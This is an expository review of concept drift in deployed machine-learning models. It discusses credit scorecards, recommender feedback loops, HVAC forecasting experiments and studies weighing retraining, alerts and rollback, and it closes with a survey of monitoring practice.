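Experiments on recorded data also cannot show how people or bacteria would respond once a model's predictions were used. Heavy use of antibiotics speeds up resistance, as Tsymbal and colleagues note, so a model that steered doctors towards one drug could change the pattern it had learned. A wholesaler's forecast affects how much stock there is to sell. A stress alert might calm the wearer or add to the stress.

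## Why deployed models need continual checking and updating

Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that a predictive model still needs work after release. Data change over time, so a test before release measures accuracy only under the conditions at that time. An expert could repeat the test and retrain the model when necessary, but an organisation with many models can't assign an expert to each. They conclude that the system itself has to keep checking the model's performance (continual validation, which they call "continuous diagnostics") and update the model.

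This argument supports checking more strongly than updating. If the data may have changed, an old test result is a poor reason to trust a model. The case for updating also assumes that the new model will be better than the old one. The point about experts depends on how many models an organization has to watch. A bank with one credit model can pay somebody to watch it, but a wholesaler that forecasts sales of several hundred products probably can't do the same for each forecast.

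### Automating the standard process

CRISP-DM, a guide from 2000, divides a data-mining project into six phases: working out what the business needs, studying the available data, preparing the data, building models, evaluating them and deploying the best one. Most of the work happens before deployment, using past records. If the model later goes wrong, an expert looks for the cause, returns to an earlier phase and retrains the model.

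Žliobaitė and colleagues propose an adaptive version in which the system prepares data, builds models and evaluates them automatically, with no manual data exploration. It can therefore repeat these steps whenever necessary. After deployment, it also monitors performance, tests for changes and sends alerts.

Skipping that manual step is risky. An analyst who plots the data before retraining might notice that a sensor has frozen or that a supplier has switched from kilograms to pounds. An automated system that monitors only the error rate could treat the fault as drift and train a new model on bad data.

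### Credit scorecards

A credit scorecard turns facts about an applicant into a score for the risk of default. According to Žliobaitė and colleagues, banks often build one from two or more years of past data. It can easily take 9 to 18 months from extracting the data to using the scorecard, and banks commonly keep it unchanged for more than five years.

If the sample covers two years and development takes one, the oldest records are three years old when the scorecard goes into use and eight years old five years later. According to the survey, a three-year gap is the best case, and the gap often exceeds eight years. If the bank has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted, even its newest labelled loan is a year old when development begins and 21 to 30 months old at launch.

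The same wait delays any check on accuracy. If borrowers' behaviour changes on launch day, some new borrowers may default within months, but the bank can't calculate the first one-year default rate until a year has passed. If it then spends 9 to 18 months on a replacement, it will have used the outdated scorecard for 21 to 30 months. More frequent checks would not remove the first year of that delay, but automating development could shorten the rest, which is a good argument for the adaptive process.

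Žliobaitė and colleagues write that when the 2007–2008 crisis came, many financial institutions were still using scorecards based on data from the early 2000s. They don't estimate how many institutions did this, or how much the old scorecards added to losses.

### When a model shapes its own data

Checking a model is also harder when the model influences the data used to check it. Žliobaitė and colleagues give the example of a recommender, which makes popular items more popular by recommending them.

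Suppose a news site puts one article at the top of its page and another at the bottom, and the first gets 500 clicks and the second gets 50. The click log seems to show that readers strongly prefer the first article, but many may never have scrolled down to the second. In a test on this log, a model that copied the old ranking would do better than one that ranked the second article higher, even if readers would have preferred the new ranking. Retraining on the log could therefore reinforce the original ranking mistake.

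For this reason, the survey calls for ways to evaluate and adapt models online, while they are in use. The news site could reverse the two articles for a small random group of readers and compare the clicks. A lender has a similar gap in its data, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, but that would cost much more than swapping two articles.

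### Pechenizkiy's 2017 agenda

In his Sydney talk in February 2017, Pechenizkiy contrasted the usual assumptions of drift research with conditions in personalised news. Apart from the differences in labels and types of drift, he listed these:

| | Research | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Future changes | Unexpected | Sometimes expected or predictable |
| True answers | Objective | Objective or a matter of opinion |
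| Background knowledge | Unavailable | Sometimes available |
| Evaluation | Simulation or replayed logs | Live users |
| Recurring changes | Unexpected and unrelated | Predictable and explainable |
| Changes in several items | Independent | One may help to predict another |

The table is his summary and is not based on a count of papers. The "research" column also describes much of his own work, because that work relied on recorded data.

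Most methods react only once a change has begun to affect the data or the errors. Pechenizkiy wanted systems to anticipate changes by recognising situations that had occurred before in the same or similar systems. As an example, Žliobaitė and colleagues cite a 2013 study of distributed systems by Ang, Pechenizkiy and others. In such systems, drift at one site may come before drift at related sites.

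Pechenizkiy also wanted systems to explain how they detect changes and what they do in response. According to the 2016 survey, this is because experts want to be certain that a control system will react when conditions change, and to understand how. He suggested the more modest aim of semi-automation, in which the system works with an expert.

Two other items on his agenda would limit updating. One is to judge whether each update brings enough benefit to be worth making. The other is "controlled adaptivity", because adversaries can exploit a model that adapts. The slides don't explain how to achieve it. For example, if a spam filter learns from messages that users mark as legitimate, spammers can open accounts and mark their own spam as legitimate.

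### When updating makes predictions worse

Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025) show in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption* that a new model can be worse than the one it replaces. They used two years of records from 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 buildings, including schools and fire stations, in Aachen, Germany. For each device, they trained models on the first year to forecast temperatures or valve positions up to 24 hours ahead. They then replayed the second year, comparing models that never changed with models that they retrained whenever a drift detector raised an alarm.

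They tried three learning algorithms with four detectors, or 12 combinations for each type of device. The table compares each combination's average error with that of the same algorithm without updates.

| | Combinations that reduced the error | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchangers | 12 of 12 | 9% to 36% better |
| Air handling units | 8 of 12 | 75% worse to 26% better |
| Boilers | 2 of 12 | 37% worse to 8% better |

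The Early Drift Detection Method, a variant of the Drift Detection Method that tracks how far apart the errors are, gave the worst results for both air handling units and boilers. It made forecasts for air handling units 55% to 75% worse.

Derzsi and colleagues suggest that updating the boiler models did not help because the original models had already captured the essential patterns. Their retraining method may also have contributed. The original models had a full year of data to learn from, with the week of the year available as an input, while each replacement learned only from the data since the previous alarm, which could be as little as 28 days. A replacement trained on four weeks in May, for example, would have no data on January. The researchers also discarded each old model without first comparing it with its replacement.

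Even where updating helped, it is unclear how much the detectors contributed. ADWIN gave the best results on the air handling units, but it typically used 14 models in the year. That is about as many as the 28-day minimum allows, so updating every four weeks without a detector might have worked as well.

### A challenge from within the field

Seasonal change is also part of a broader criticism of research on data streams, which studies learning from continuously arriving data. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define concept drift as an unforeseeable change. By this definition, hot summers and cold winters are not drift, because they belong to the pattern the model should learn. Žliobaitė took a similar view in 2010. For the Aachen boilers, this would be a reason to keep at least a full year of data and include the date as an input, instead of treating each change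 of season as new.

Read and Žliobaitė also object to the common assumption that a model must learn from each case as it arrives and must not store old cases. They argue that the continuous arrival of data doesn't determine how often a model should learn from them. In their view, researchers often put too much weight on detecting drift accurately when the task is to make good predictions. Many also test their methods on artificial data or on small datasets that are decades old. Read and Žliobaitė drew on an informal survey of contacts in banking, energy, medicine and other industries. They note that very little evidence has been published on which kinds of drift occur in practice.

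Their criticism weakens the case for constant updating, since a model may stay accurate for a long time if its inputs already account for regular changes. The case for checking still holds, because if drift is unforeseeable, no test before release can rule it out.

### Retraining, alerting and rolling back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that can retrain a model, alert a person, or return to the previous model. The policy retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector signals drift but another condition isn't met, the policy alerts a person. During a trial, each new model handles a fifth of the incoming cases and then all of them, while the old model stays in reserve. If the new model does clearly worse, the system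 returns to the old one.

The researchers simulated this policy and several simpler ones on 13 data streams, eight of them public and five with artificial changes added. They scored each policy by its net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r N_r − C_a N_a − C_b N_b,

where N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. Each C is the cost of one such action, measured in wrong predictions. An alert cost 5% as much as a retraining, and a rollback 20%.

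They had expected the three-response policy to do best overall, but it didn't. When one retraining counted against the score as much as one wrong prediction, a simpler policy that retrained either on a schedule or at every alarm scored best on every stream. On forest cover data, retraining at every alarm scored about 401,000, compared with 237,000 for never updating. The only stream where updating brought no benefit was one of poker hands with no known drift, on which the scheduled policy retrained 379 times.

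Removing the trial of new models, and with it the option to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams at this low cost. Sadeghian and colleagues found that the trial rejected many new models that would have been worth using. Retraining at every alarm did better than the three-response policy even on a stream with subtly corrupted data, which rollback was meant to handle.

The trial also takes time. With their default settings, the number of cases from the start of a drift to the end of the trial is roughly

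L = max(D, τ + 0.7W) + (τ + 300/0.2) + (τ + 600),

where D is the number of cases needed to detect the drift, τ is the label delay in cases and W is the size of the training window. The numbers 300 and 600 are the labelled cases required in the two stages of the trial. With τ = 800, W = 2,700 and fairly quick detection, L is 6,390 cases. If the next drift comes sooner than that, the system never catches up. The label delay enters the formula three times, so a lender that waits a year for its labels would need at least three years.

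On four streams, the cautious three-response policy beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every alarm and never updating, provided that the burden of each retraining, measured in wrong predictions, fell within a certain range. For the forest data, that range was about 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. Below it, frequent retraining was better, and above it, leaving the model alone was. The researchers don't know whether the real burden of retraining falls within these ranges.

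They also tested a policy that weighs costs and benefits, as Pechenizkiy had proposed. It retrains after an alarm only if

Δ × H ≥ C_r,

where Δ is the loss of accuracy and H is the expected number of cases before the next change. If accuracy has dropped by five percentage points and the next change is 2,000 cases away, a new model could prevent 100 errors, so retraining is worthwhile if it costs no more than that. This policy beat the three-response policy on 10 of the 13 streams when a retraining cost one or ten wrong predictions. At a cost of 1,000, it almost stopped retraining on the forest data, and its accuracy there fell to 42.5%.

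Twelve of the 13 streams come from only five original datasets. Two of these, on electricity prices and forest cover, date from the 1990s, so Read and Žliobaitė's criticism of old test data applies to them. The simulation also can't show the value of alerts, because nobody in it responds to them. In a real organisation, an alert might lead somebody to repair a broken data feed.

Automatic updating therefore makes sense when labels arrive quickly, retraining takes few resources and there is enough recent data to train a good replacement. Labels for credit scorecards arrive slowly, and the Aachen boilers may not have had enough recent data. Checking is useful in more situations, because it can also lead to a decision to keep the old model. However, late labels limit what any check can find, and somebody has to act on the result.

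### Monitoring in practice

In 2016, Žliobaitė and colleagues wrote that they knew of no fully automated adaptive system that worked, though they thought parts of one might exist in industry. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even monitoring still takes a lot of manual work. It reviews 136 publications, including 36 from outside the formal research literature, such as company blogs and software documentation. Cloud companies and specialist firms now sell tools that track accuracy and data changes and send alerts, but practitioners still find it tedious to set up and maintain monitors and to work out what caused an alert. Few of the publications dealt with automating this work.

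Labels also remain scarce. Nearly half of the publications described monitoring methods that need no labels and often look for shifts in a model's inputs. As Naveed and colleagues point out, such shifts do not always affect accuracy, and these monitors can also miss real drift.

Only about 13% of the reviewed publications evaluated their work in an industrial setting. More than half relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or similar tests, and nearly a quarter contained no proper evaluation. The review counts publications, not companies, and excludes large language models and studies of how to adapt a system after a problem, so it can't show how many models now update themselves. Sadeghian and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners who routinely pass problems to a colleague or restore an earlier model.
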